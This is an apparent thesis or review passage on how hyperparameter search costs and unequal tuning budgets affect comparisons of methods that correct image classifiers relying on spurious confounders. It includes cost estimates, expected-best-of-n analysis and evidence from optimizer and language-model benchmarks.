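where *z₀* is the generator's internal code for the original image and *z* is the altered code. The two norms measure how far the code has moved. At each step, the search moves *z* by a step size η times the gradient. This looks like four settings, but doubling β, λ₁ and λ₂ while halving η leaves every step unchanged. One can fix any one of the four and lose nothing, which cuts a three-value grid by a factor of three.

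Other settings have two effects. In SCE-LITE-HQ, one threshold determines which regions count as unchanged. The method uses it both to keep each edit local and to steer later counterfactuals away from regions already edited, so adjusting it to get smaller edits also changes how varied the counterfactuals are.

Explainer settings can also sit inside the training of the classifier itself. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, train a model from scratch so that its counterfactuals come out plausible and respect limits on what can change, such as a loan applicant's age. This is not model correction as defined here, but its inventory shows how settings can depend on one another. Their objective is

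L = L_class + λ_div · L_div + λ_adv · L_adv + λ_reg · L_reg

The divergence term L_div compares finished counterfactuals with real examples of the target class. The adversarial term L_adv uses unfinished counterfactuals from earlier in the search as difficult training examples, and L_reg keeps the quantities inside the divergence term from growing too large. Users have to choose the weights on these three terms, the number of search steps, the probability at which a counterfactual counts as finished, the number of counterfactuals per round, and the penalty inside the search. Three values for each of these seven settings make 2,187 configurations.

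The seven settings interact, but a grid treats them as independent. If the search has few steps and the required probability is high, few counterfactuals reach that probability, so the divergence term has little effect whatever its weight. A researcher who varied only λ_div in that case would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters. Each trial also requires a complete training run with fresh counterfactuals, because the model changes during training and old counterfactuals go out of date.

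### What one trial costs

The length of a list of settings is a poor guide to how long it takes to search. Delzer and Bender report enough run times to estimate roughly how long the search takes for four of the five methods.

P-ClArC requires little compute. Computing a pattern CAV takes seconds even without a GPU, and fine-tuning usually took one to two minutes. At that rate, running all 148 configurations on one dataset version takes 2.5 to 5 hours.

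Group DRO often needed several hundred epochs and sometimes more than a thousand, though no run took longer than two hours. Five runs could therefore take up to ten hours. The "extensive" search for P-ClArC may have used less computing time than the five values tried for Group DRO, so a table that reports only the number of trials can give the wrong impression of which method's tuning took longer.

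The running time of RR-ClArC has to be estimated. Each epoch takes 10% to 100% longer than ordinary training, depending on the layer. Delzer and Bender give a limit of 100 epochs when they describe their set-up, but later mention runs of more than 200. If P-ClArC's 25 epochs take two minutes, each takes about five seconds. At that rate, 200 epochs of RR-ClArC would take between 18 and 33 minutes, and a grid of 2,664 such runs would occupy one machine for one to two months for one dataset version. Delzer and Bender covered nine versions, five of them twice because of the SpRAy labels. Either most runs were much shorter, or many ran in parallel, or the grid was much coarser than the ranges allow.

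For CFKD they give no run time, only the judgement that it was the most demanding method. Its cost has a part that one pays once and a part that recurs with every trial:

- The diffusion model depends only on the training images, so one model can serve every trial on a dataset version. If its own training settings are part of the search, this saving disappears.
- The surrogate copies a particular classifier. It can serve several searches on the same student, but a second round of CFKD starts from a changed student and needs a new surrogate.
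- The counterfactuals recur with every change to SCE. With up to *T* steps per search, a trial takes up to 4,000 × *T* forward and backward passes through the diffusion model.
- The final retraining updates only the last layer for up to 20 epochs, which costs almost nothing by comparison.

If each search takes 100 steps and each step takes a tenth of a second, one batch of counterfactuals takes 11 hours and the grid of 59,049 configurations takes about 75 years. The true speed could easily be ten times higher or lower, but the grid would be infeasible either way.

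Choosing the number of epochs by feedback accuracy requires more counterfactuals, because each candidate network needs its own. With 200 validation images and 20 epochs, generating just one counterfactual per image after each epoch would add 200 × 20 = 4,000, as many as the trial already needed for training.

A human teacher who spends five seconds on each pair of images needs about five and a half hours for a batch of 4,000. Trying ten SCE configurations would then take 55 hours of the teacher's time, and for medical images the teacher would have to be a specialist.

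SpRAy also needs human time. Delzer and Bender found that automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. Three layers, three ways of preparing the heatmaps and three values for the number of dimensions give 27 versions. Plotting each version separately for the two classes, with two plotting techniques, gives 108 plots. At two minutes per plot, this work takes more than three and a half hours before anyone runs a correction.

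| Method | One-off cost | One trial | Illustrative grid | Cost of the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Group labels | A few epochs on 32 images | 1 | Negligible |
| Group DRO | Group labels | Up to 2 hours | 5 | Up to 10 hours |
| P-ClArC | Confounder labels | 1 to 2 minutes | 148 | 2.5 to 5 hours |
| RR-ClArC | Confounder labels | 18 to 33 minutes at 200 epochs | 2,664 | 1 to 2 months |
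| CFKD | Diffusion model, surrogate and teacher | 4,000 counterfactuals and judgements | 59,049 | 236 million counterfactuals |

The table shows why Delzer and Bender could search P-ClArC's settings thoroughly but CFKD's hardly at all. The grids in the last three rows are not equally fine, so the table cannot be used to determine which method is "hardest to tune".

### Where default values come from

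When a hyperparameter search would take too much compute, researchers use the default values that come with the code. Someone chose these defaults by trying values and keeping the ones that did well, but tuning budgets don't count that earlier work, so the budget appears to be zero.

How much an inherited default helps depends on the data used to develop it. In the SCE paper, Bender and colleagues had already run CFKD with SCE on versions of three of the five datasets in the 2026 comparison (Squares, the watermarked smile data and Camelyon17). This may help explain why the default settings usually worked on those datasets, although they failed on asymmetric Camelyon17. Group DRO's learning rate of 0.0001 also came from published code, but that code was for training from scratch, so the rate was less likely to suit an already trained student.

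Defaults also change without a reported search. In the SCE paper, Bender and colleagues generated one or two counterfactuals per image, because few images allow more distinct changes than that. Delzer and Bender generated four. This may well be a sensible choice for CFKD, which needs many new images, but an inventory should record the reason for it.

It is useful to report the source of each value that the researchers did not search for themselves, the datasets used in that source, and whether those datasets overlap with the ones in the comparison. A method may need no search when its defaults suit the data, but could need a long one on a new kind of image.

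### Swapping the explainer

The largest choice in CFKD is the explainer. In their 2025 CFKD paper, Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three other diffusion-based explainers (ACE, DiME and FastDiME) and changed nothing else in the procedure. The table gives AGA in per cent on the symmetric versions with 1,000 images.

| Explainer | Squares | Smiling | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
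| FastDiME | 88.1 | 60.6 | 50.8 |
| DiME | 51.1 | 62.1 | 48.4 |
| ACE | 51.1 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
| None (uncorrected student) | 51.1 | 51.4 | 55.3 |

On Squares, the choice of explainer changes the result by 43.4 points, three times CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC on that dataset. ACE does as well as SCE on the smile data but brings no improvement on the other two datasets. On Camelyon17, DiME and FastDiME make the student worse than it was before correction.

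Changing the explainer would also change the ranking of the correction methods. Averaged over these three datasets, CFKD scores 84.3% with SCE, 66.5% with FastDiME, 61.9% with ACE and 53.9% with DiME. In the same paper, RR-ClArC averages 76.2% and P-ClArC 72.2%. CFKD is therefore the best method with SCE, but falls behind both ClArC methods with any of the other explainers. A reader who sees only "CFKD" in a results table cannot tell which of these four versions was tested.

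The SCE paper helps to explain the failures. On Squares, ACE changed the classifier's decision for only 3.4% of images, so CFKD would have had almost nothing to add to the training data. On the watermarked faces, DiME changed the decision for 88.5% of images, but only 12.4% of those changes also worked on a separately trained copy of the classifier. Most of its counterfactuals exploited quirks of one network rather than showing a feature that a retrained network could learn from.

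Each explainer has its own step sizes and penalties, but Bender and colleagues give one score per explainer and do not report a separate search for each. They probably knew best how to set SCE, their own method. The low scores of ACE, DiME and FastDiME may therefore partly reflect unsuitable settings, so unequal tuning may affect comparisons between explainers as well as between correction methods.

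A comparison between the two papers gives some reason to suspect this. In the SCE paper, Bender and colleagues measured the gain, defined as the share of the student's errors that CFKD removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (error rate before)

The AGA scores from the CFKD paper convert directly to gains. With FastDiME on Squares, for example, the gain is (88.1 − 51.1) / (100 − 51.1) = 75.7%.

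| Explainer | Squares: SCE paper | Squares: CFKD paper | Smiling: SCE paper | Smiling: CFKD paper | Camelyon17: SCE paper | Camelyon17: CFKD paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.8 | 57.6 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 22.0 | −3.8 | −15.4 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 75.7 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 16.3 | −10.1 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 88.8 | 69.6 | 58.0 | 22.0 | 52.3 |

SCE comes first in every column, so its advantage looks solid, but the order of the other three methods is not reliable. In one paper, FastDiME slightly harms the student on Squares (−3.3%) and helps it on Camelyon17. In the other, it helps the student on Squares (75.7%) and harms it on Camelyon17. The experiments differ in the students' starting weights, which were pretrained in the SCE paper and random in the CFKD paper, and in their Camelyon17 samples. Even so, such a large gap on a dataset of plain coloured squares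 shows that a single score is weak evidence about an explainer whose settings nobody has explored.

### Removing parts of SCE

Bender and colleagues also switched off SCE's four main mechanisms one at a time on Squares. The results give a rough idea of which settings to consider first.

| Version of SCE | Images whose decision changed | Gain after CFKD |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 93.4% |
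| Without blocking of earlier changes | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Without the sparsity mechanism | 100.0% | 68.7% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Without the smooth surrogate | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The surrogate matters most, because without it the search gets stuck almost everywhere and CFKD has nothing to learn from. Blocking earlier changes adds only 3.5 points of gain on Squares, which has one confounder, so it is reasonable to leave its exact rule untuned when time is short. The rule could matter more on a dataset with several confounders, where a second counterfactual can reveal something new.

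Switching off a mechanism is a much bigger change than adjusting it. The experiment shows that SCE needs a smooth surrogate, but a surrogate trained with half as much MixUp might work equally well. Removing one part at a time also doesn't show how the parts interact. A weaker surrogate might be harmless with a small step size but ruin the results with a large one.

The changed decisions in the middle column can be counted without retraining. A low count is a good reason to discard a configuration, but a configuration should not be kept because its count is high. Counting would have exposed the missing surrogate at once, but not the missing sparsity mechanism. Without that mechanism, the gain falls by a quarter even though every image still changes class. In the comparison of explainers on Camelyon17, the count is misleading: DiME changed the decision for 93.0% of images and made the student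 worse, while SCE changed it for 53.0% and improved it.

### RR-ClArC settings that do not carry over

Delzer and Bender found that an RR-ClArC configuration that did well on one dataset could fail completely on another, even between the symmetric and asymmetric versions of the same images. A single large search is therefore not enough to find settings for every dataset. Small adjustments also sometimes changed both validation and test AGA drastically.

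Part of the explanation may be that the right λ depends on the size of the activations. Suppose the activations at one layer are ten times as large as at another, with the head scaled to give the same output. A given change in an activation then has a tenth of the effect, so the gradient is ten times smaller. The penalty squares the gradient along the CAV, so it is 100 times smaller, and λ has to be 100 times larger to compensate. Activation size differs between students and between layers within a student, which would account for a search range spanning eight powers of ten. It also means that a good λ for one layer is little help in choosing λ for the next. The cosine version of the penalty divides out the length of the gradient, so it needs a different λ again.

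One remedy is to set the starting value of λ relative to the size of the two losses, for example so that the penalty initially makes up a tenth of the total. The search is then over a proportion, which is more likely to mean the same thing on different datasets. It is unclear whether this would make RR-ClArC's settings transferable, since differences in scale may not be the main cause of the instability.

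P-ClArC has no λ and behaved more steadily, but its settings matter too. The best layer for hair colour differed between the two versions of that dataset. On Follicles, the selected configuration used a linear classifier's weights as the CAV and reached a test AGA of 76.6%. Using the pattern CAV instead, with the other settings unchanged, would have given 81.1%. The test set is so small, though, that a few images could account for much of this difference.

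### How SpRAy's results depend on the layer

SpRAy runs before the correction, so a poor choice of its settings affects every method that uses its labels. Delzer and Bender found that the layer they took the heatmaps from had the strongest influence. On symmetric Squares, layer 6 separated bright from dark backgrounds clearly, while layer 12 broke the large group into fragments and mixed up the rest. For the smile data, Camelyon17 and Follicles, one of the last two layers before the output usually worked best. Simple cues such as background brightness seem to be clearest early in the network, but this is a loose rule, and Delzer and Bender still needed a lot of trial and error.

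Choosing the settings that made a few heatmaps easiest to read did not work either. Clear heatmaps often led to useless clusters on the CelebA faces, and hard-to-read ones often led to excellent clusters on Squares. Good clusters seem to depend on heatmaps looking alike within a group and different between groups, which one cannot see from a handful of images.

The label errors can be large in the minority groups, where they do the most harm. In the symmetric smile data, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. Of the 12 smiling faces it assigned to the faint-watermark group, seven were correct. On Squares, SpRAy made only two errors among 21 images for the corresponding minority groups.

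Better settings cannot solve every case. On symmetric Camelyon17, a few healthy-class images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast. On the hair-colour data, it often grouped faces by background colour. These clusters may have reflected real shortcuts that the classifier had learned, which is what SpRAy is meant to find. But the researcher knew which confounder to look for and could reject them. Someone without that knowledge could not tell a failed configuration from a successful one, so the search effort that Delzer and Bender describe is probably a lower bound on what a real user would need.

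### Two measures of sensitivity

The evidence so far consists of individual comparisons, and a more systematic account needs a number that works for every method. There are two natural candidates. Let *A(c)* be the test AGA of configuration *c*. The tuning gain is the improvement from the default to the best configuration tried:

tuning gain = A(best) − A(default)

The spread is the standard deviation of *A(c)* over configurations drawn at random from stated ranges. Both use test scores, which is acceptable here because they are used to describe the method, not to pick a model for the results table.

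The explainer swap is a small example if we treat the explainer as a setting with four values. On Squares, the scores are 51.1, 51.1, 88.1 and 94.5, with a mean of 71.2 and a sample standard deviation of 23.4 points. The gain from tuning depends on which explainer counts as the default.

| Measure, in points of AGA | Squares | Smiling | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning gain with SCE as the default | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
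| Tuning gain with ACE as the default | 43.4 | 0.2 | 23.4 |
| Spread over the four explainers | 23.4 | 10.5 | 13.9 |

With SCE as the default, the tuning gain is zero everywhere, but the large spread shows that the choice of explainer matters a great deal and that SCE is an excellent default. When a method has a small tuning gain and a large spread, its developers have already done the tuning. The tuning gain is all a user needs if they keep the default, but they need the spread if they have to change it because the images are new or the default fails.

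The four explainers were hand-picked, so the spread here is only an illustration. In a real measurement, the spread would depend largely on the ranges of the settings and how values are drawn from them. Drawing λ evenly between 0.1 and 10⁷ would almost always give values in the millions, whereas drawing its exponent evenly covers all the powers of ten. Ranges that include absurd values make any method look fragile. The tuning gain also depends on the number of trials, since the best of 100 configurations will usually beat the best of ten, so a gain reported without that number means little.

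Chance inflates both the spread and the tuning gain. To correct the spread, one can repeat the default configuration with several random seeds and subtract the variance of those scores from the variance over configurations. If the standard deviation is 6 points over configurations and 3 points over seeds, the settings account for √(36 − 9) ≈ 5.2 points. The simplest safeguard for the tuning gain is to rerun the best configuration with new seeds and use the average, because its first score was probably lucky.

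Measuring the spread with 20 random configurations would take 20 to 40 minutes for P-ClArC. For CFKD it would take 80,000 counterfactuals, plus those needed for feedback accuracy. Varying one setting at a time would not reduce the work, since ten settings with three values each require 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 configurations, and it would miss interactions between settings. Measuring only on Squares is more realistic, because its images are only 64 pixels wide and anyone can see whether a counterfactual changed the square or the background. This could at least identify the settings that make SCE fail outright, though different settings may matter for stained tissue.

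## How unequal tuning budgets change a ranking

A method whose score varies widely between configurations can gain more from a long search than one whose score barely changes. Two methods can therefore swap ranks as the number of trials grows, even if both always get the same number. If only one of them gets a long search, that alone can reverse the ranking. Most of the evidence comes from language models, image generators and optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training. Studies of methods against confounders have similar results, but there are fewer of them.

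### The expected best of n trials

Suppose a researcher draws *n* configurations at random, runs each once and keeps the best. Let *V* be the score of one randomly drawn configuration, and let *F(v)* be the probability that *V* is at most *v*. The best of the *n* scores, V*ₙ, is at most *v* only if all *n* scores are. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

P(V*ₙ ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

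For example, if 80% of configurations score 75 or less, a single trial has a 20% chance of beating 75. With ten trials, the chance that at least one beats it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

The expected best score is the average of V*ₙ over this distribution:

E[V*ₙ] = ∫ v · n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ f(v) dv

Here *f(v)* is the density of *V*, which measures how common scores near *v* are. The factor *n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹* equals 1 when *n* = 1, so the result is the ordinary mean. As *n* grows, the factor puts more weight on the highest scores.

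If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral reduces to

E[V*ₙ] = μ + σ · mₙ

where *mₙ* is the expected largest value among *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean μ contributes the same amount at every budget. The spread σ contributes nothing at one trial and more with every trial after that.

### Where two curves cross

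Suppose method A's scores across hyperparameter configurations have a mean of 75 and a spread of 1, while method B's have a mean of 70 and a spread of 5. B is usually worse than A, but some of its configurations are excellent.

| Trials | mₙ | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 76.9 | 79.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 77.5 | 82.5 |

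The curves cross where 75 + mₙ = 70 + 5mₙ, which gives mₙ = 1.25. This lies between the values of mₙ for five trials (1.16) and six (1.27), so A leads when each method gets up to five trials, and B leads from six onwards.

If A gets a hundred trials and B gets only one, A wins by 77.5 to 70.0, although B would win by 79.3 to 76.9 if both had twenty. B would need ten trials to overtake A's hundred. A reader who saw only the two final scores could not tell which of these budgets produced them.

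A win is better evidence for a method when that method had the smaller tuning budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that raising such a winner's budget to match its rival's will not change the result. A win on the larger budget could come from the method, the budget or both. CFKD led the 2026 comparison despite its short search, so a search as long as its rivals' would not remove its lead.

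But the rule applies only to budgets up to the rival's. A with one trial (75.0) beats B with three (74.2), and A still wins when both have three, but B wins when both have twenty. A method that wins untuned can therefore still lose to the same rival once both are tuned more thoroughly.

These figures are averages over many searches, so a single search can turn out differently. With twenty trials each, B's best score has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and A would still finish ahead in roughly 18% of comparisons.

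The example's most important assumption is that the score used to pick a configuration equals its true quality. In practice, researchers pick by a noisy validation score, so a lucky configuration can displace a better one. With two validation images per minority group, as in most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the gain from extra trials could be much smaller than the formula gives.

The normal distribution is also a simplification, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and correction methods often have a cluster of configurations that fail completely, as CFKD did on Squares with two of its four explainers. B's 82.5 at a hundred trials depends on a few excellent configurations, and a method whose accuracy had a firm upper limit would stop improving after fewer trials.

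The formula also assumes that each trial is an independent random draw and uses the same amount of compute. People who tune by hand learn from earlier trials and stop bad ones early. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) raises this objection to comparing optimizers by random search. An optimizer that fails badly at most settings looks poor under random search, but a person who stops the failed runs after a few minutes may find it usable. The same could be true of SCE, where a quick count of changed decisions exposes some bad configurations.

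### Drawing the curve from trials already run

Nobody needs to repeat a search many times to estimate the expected best score. Dodge and colleagues showed that the scores from a single random search are enough. They replace *F* by the share of recorded scores at or below *v*, written P̂:

E[V*ₙ] ≈ Σ v · [ P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P̂(V < v)ⁿ ]

The sum runs over the distinct scores, and the bracket is the estimated probability that the best of *n* trials equals *v*. As a small example, treat the four explainers on Squares as if they were random configurations, with AGA scores of 51.1, 51.1, 88.1 and 94.5. For two trials, the weights are:

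- 0.5² = 0.25 for 51.1
- 0.75² − 0.5² = 0.3125 for 88.1
- 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375 for 94.5

The estimate is 81.7, compared with a mean of 71.2 for one trial.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for any *n* above one, unless all configurations score the same. The formula can draw the same recorded trial twice, and the repeat cannot raise the best score. They instead average the best score over all sets of *n* different trials. Four scores form six pairs. The best score is 51.1 in one pair, 88.1 in two and 94.5 in three, so the average is 85.1, more than three points above the earlier estimate.

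This bias can reverse a ranking. Tang and colleagues simulated searches for two text classifiers, with score distributions modelled on real results. With 25 recorded trials, the original formula ranked the simpler network higher at budgets of 20 to 25, although the other was better. They also tested the bootstrap, which is commonly used to compute error bars by resampling the recorded scores. With 50 recorded trials, its 95% intervals for the best score in 20 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Estimates at the largest budgets depend on the few highest scores and are the least reliable.

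### Language models and image generators

Researchers learned how much tuning matters partly by retesting old baselines. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the older LSTM network with two newer designs, the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, a design produced by an automated search. An automatic tuner chose settings such as the learning rate and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. For one of the LSTMs, the tuner ran about 1,500 trials.

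The table gives perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, for networks with 24 to 28 million weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Network | Earlier published result | After the new search |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 real, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is small but probably not chance. They suspect that the RHN's developers had tuned it more thoroughly than its rivals, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. They also adjusted details of the networks and their regularisation, so the new search was not the only change.

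Their results on a second dataset, Wikitext-2, isolate the effect of tuning better. An LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with settings borrowed from Penn Treebank, and the same kind of network improved to 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2. The tuned RHN and NAS scored 75.6 and 69.8, so the LSTM came first with its own settings but would have come last with the borrowed ones. CFKD also ran mostly on borrowed settings in the 2026 comparison.

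In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs) at different tuning budgets. GANs learn to produce images by training one network to generate them and another to tell them from real ones. Lucic and colleagues ran 100 random configurations of each variant on four image collections, then resampled from those runs to estimate the best result each variant would reach at every smaller budget.

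No variant was consistently best. Given enough tuning trials, most reached similar image quality, and a "bad" variant with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. Hyperparameter ranges narrowed on one dataset worked well on the others for some variants and poorly for others. The study took almost seven years of GPU time, which shows why few papers introducing a new method include such a comparison.

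In text classification, Dodge and colleagues found crossings like the one between A and B. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple linear method) and a convolutional network, sorting film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the network did better with more. The best configurations reached 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, so a comparison of only those figures would have ranked the network first.

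The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in trials or in time. Training took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU and 39 seconds for the network on a GPU, so ten trials of the network take as long as 250 trials of logistic regression. If the methods were compared at equal time, their ranking would change at a different budget, or might not change at all.

Dodge and colleagues did measure the budget in time in another experiment, which compared three ways of representing words for the same kind of task. Plain word vectors worked best for budgets under two hours. Between about six hours and a day, adding features from a pretrained language model and leaving that model unchanged worked better. With about ten days, fine-tuning the language model as well worked best. An earlier study had recommended leaving the model unchanged, but this was the best choice for only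 part of that range of budgets.

The curve can also show how much random search it would take to match settings whose tuning history nobody recorded. Dodge and colleagues randomly searched the settings of a published question-answering model and found that the expected best score matched the published one after 55 trials, or 18 days on a GPU. The original paper had not reported a search. Applied to SCE's default settings, the same calculation would show how many random trials are needed for the expected best score to match the default's.

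### Why two studies of optimizers disagreed

The number of trials is only part of a tuning budget, because the trials also have to cover the right values. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that the range of settings searched may be the single most important reason for published optimizer rankings.

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step, and Adam also scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Momentum becomes plain gradient descent when that fraction is zero, and Adam behaves almost like momentum when ε, a normally small constant in a denominator, is very large. A perfectly tuned Adam therefore cannot do worse than perfectly tuned momentum.

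Earlier studies had reported that Adam did worse than other optimizers. Choi and colleagues reproduced one of these results on small photographs by tuning only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned the momentum setting and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. In a second reproduction with another network, Adam did worse than the momentum optimizer when they tuned only the learning rate, but better when they tuned every setting. The best values of ε across four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude, so leaving ε at its default had put Adam at a serious disadvantage.

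This gives a useful check for model correction. A researcher can always keep the original student, so no method should score below it if selection is reliable. RR-ClArC scored below it on Follicles with SpRAy labels, so either the student was not among the candidates or the selection score ranked a worse network above it.

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) ran many random configurations of each optimizer on nine tasks, then simulated searches of different lengths by sampling from the stored results. With budgets of up to 16 trials, tuning only Adam's learning rate gave better average results than tuning all its settings on every classification task. With more trials, full tuning did better on average on three of those tasks. But even at the largest budgets, the worst quarter of the full searches did much worse than the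 worst quarter of the learning-rate-only searches. Over all nine tasks, full tuning remained 2% to 3% behind.

Choi and colleagues recommend tuning every hyperparameter when tens of trials are possible, while Teja S and colleagues recommend tuning only the learning rate. The recommendations differ mostly because the two groups set their search ranges differently before the counted trials began. Choi and colleagues ran preliminary searches to choose ranges for each optimizer and task, after which fewer than 20 trials were often enough. They acknowledge that the effort behind a search range is hard to quantify, since the range also reflects years of experience with similar models. Teja S and colleagues used the same ranges for all tasks, as someone facing an unfamiliar problem would have to, though they too needed initial runs to set them.

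They therefore propose treating the search range and the probability of drawing each value as part of the method. This rule also makes sense for explainer-based correction. RR-ClArC's formula is the same whether λ is drawn from eight powers of ten or from two well-chosen ones, but its curve is different. With only two values, the method will look much easier to tune, and its budget will not include the work of finding that narrow range.

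### Evidence since 2025

The problem persists in much larger models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested eleven optimizers for training language models. Developers of newer optimizers had often reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, a variant of Adam that is the standard choice. A speed-up of 2 means that AdamW needs twice as much training data to reach the same loss.

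Wen and colleagues found that many earlier papers had taken the settings for their baseline, AdamW, from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. For a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that is twice as fast as the untuned AdamW is then only as fast as the tuned one.

They then tuned all the optimizers by the same procedure. Starting from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper, they varied one setting at a time over a grid and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. For each of six combinations of model size and amount of data, they repeated this until no change met that threshold. For larger runs, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted between those combinations, and for the largest runs they extrapolated these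 settings from the trend.

After this, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. Some of the newer optimizers are better, but by far less than their developers had reported. Small tuning errors could change the ranking. Doubling the best learning rate for Soap, one of the faster optimizers, removed its advantage over Mars, a weaker optimizer. Giving all optimizers the same settings would also have been unfair, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

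Even careful tuning did not fully settle the order. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars, but another group that benchmarked optimizers at about the same time found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size (the number of examples processed per step) and partly to learning rates that the other group did not tune separately at larger scales.

A search can also find good settings long before it gives a stable ranking. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, compares rankings at smaller budgets with the ranking after a full search of up to 200 trials per algorithm and dataset. On tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force of a motor, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but agreement with the final ranking rose more slowly. On tasks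 with a fixed list of actions, the ranking settled within the first 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept improving.

Stopping a comparison when the scores level off can give an unreliable ranking. If two methods are both within a point of their best scores, further tuning can improve them only slightly, but the gap between them is also small. A little more tuning of either method could reverse RR-ClArC's narrow win over CFKD on asymmetric Squares.

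The budget a paper states may also differ from what each method used. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a case in which three systems that automatically choose and tune machine-learning models received the same time budget as a parameter. Two treated it as a hard limit, but the researchers' own system checked it only between steps of a loop and so could run over. The researchers recommend reporting each system's actual running time alongside the nominal budget.

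Giving each method the same number of trials does not make a comparison fair if one is tuned on more informative data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compares deliberate tuning on the test set with proper tuning on validation data. The rank of 18 of the 40 models differed between the two. Tuning on the test set gives a method better information rather than a longer search, but either advantage can move it up the final table even if the method is no better.

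### Evidence from methods against confounders

Plain training is the baseline that every method against confounders should beat, but it often receives the least tuning. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun report in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) that two groups found plain training can be surprisingly robust with enough tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) studied it in the related field of domain generalisation, where a model has to work on data from new sources, and Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied it for misleading cues.

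Delzer and Bender's comparison has no baseline of this kind. They selected the student by overall accuracy but most of the corrected networks by AGA. Some of the gain over the student could therefore come from fine-tuning and from choosing among many versions by a better criterion. A row for plain fine-tuning, with as many trials as RR-ClArC and selection by AGA, would show how much. This only requires adding λ = 0 to the RR-ClArC grid.

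The clearest case involves a simple remedy, balancing the classes. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill et al., 2024) studies upsampling, which draws examples of the rarer class more often until each class is equally frequent in training. Upsampling needs only class labels. The paper's CelebA data contain 5.7 times as many non-blond as blond faces, and few of the blond faces are men.

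Upsampling worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, both on CelebA and on a set of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network trains on the few examples in the smallest group so often that it memorises them. Without extensive tuning, upsampling could be no better than leaving the classes unbalanced. Stopping at the right epoch appeared to prevent most of the drop.

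Idrissi and colleagues (2022) got good results with upsampling on the same datasets but, according to LaBonte and colleagues, tuned it extensively using group labels. Upsampling is thus a strong method when those labels and many tuning trials are available, but possibly useless otherwise. The contrast is probably sharper than in ordinary use, because LaBonte and colleagues deliberately trained to the end, on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual. Neither paper increased the tuning budget gradually to find where upsampling starts to work well.

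A method's rank can depend on the dataset as well as on tuning. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods on several benchmarks. DFR had the highest WGA on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue for the kind of bird, and the second lowest on NICO++, another image collection. Isolating the effect of the tuning budget requires varying only the budget while keeping the dataset, split and starting network fixed.

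None of the studies discussed so far measures how unequal tuning budgets affect the ranking of an explainer-based correction method. The evidence that unequal tuning distorts rankings of P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD comes from results in other fields, the instability of RR-ClArC's scores and the large effect of swapping CFKD's explainer. These are strong reasons to expect an effect, but they don't show its size or direction.

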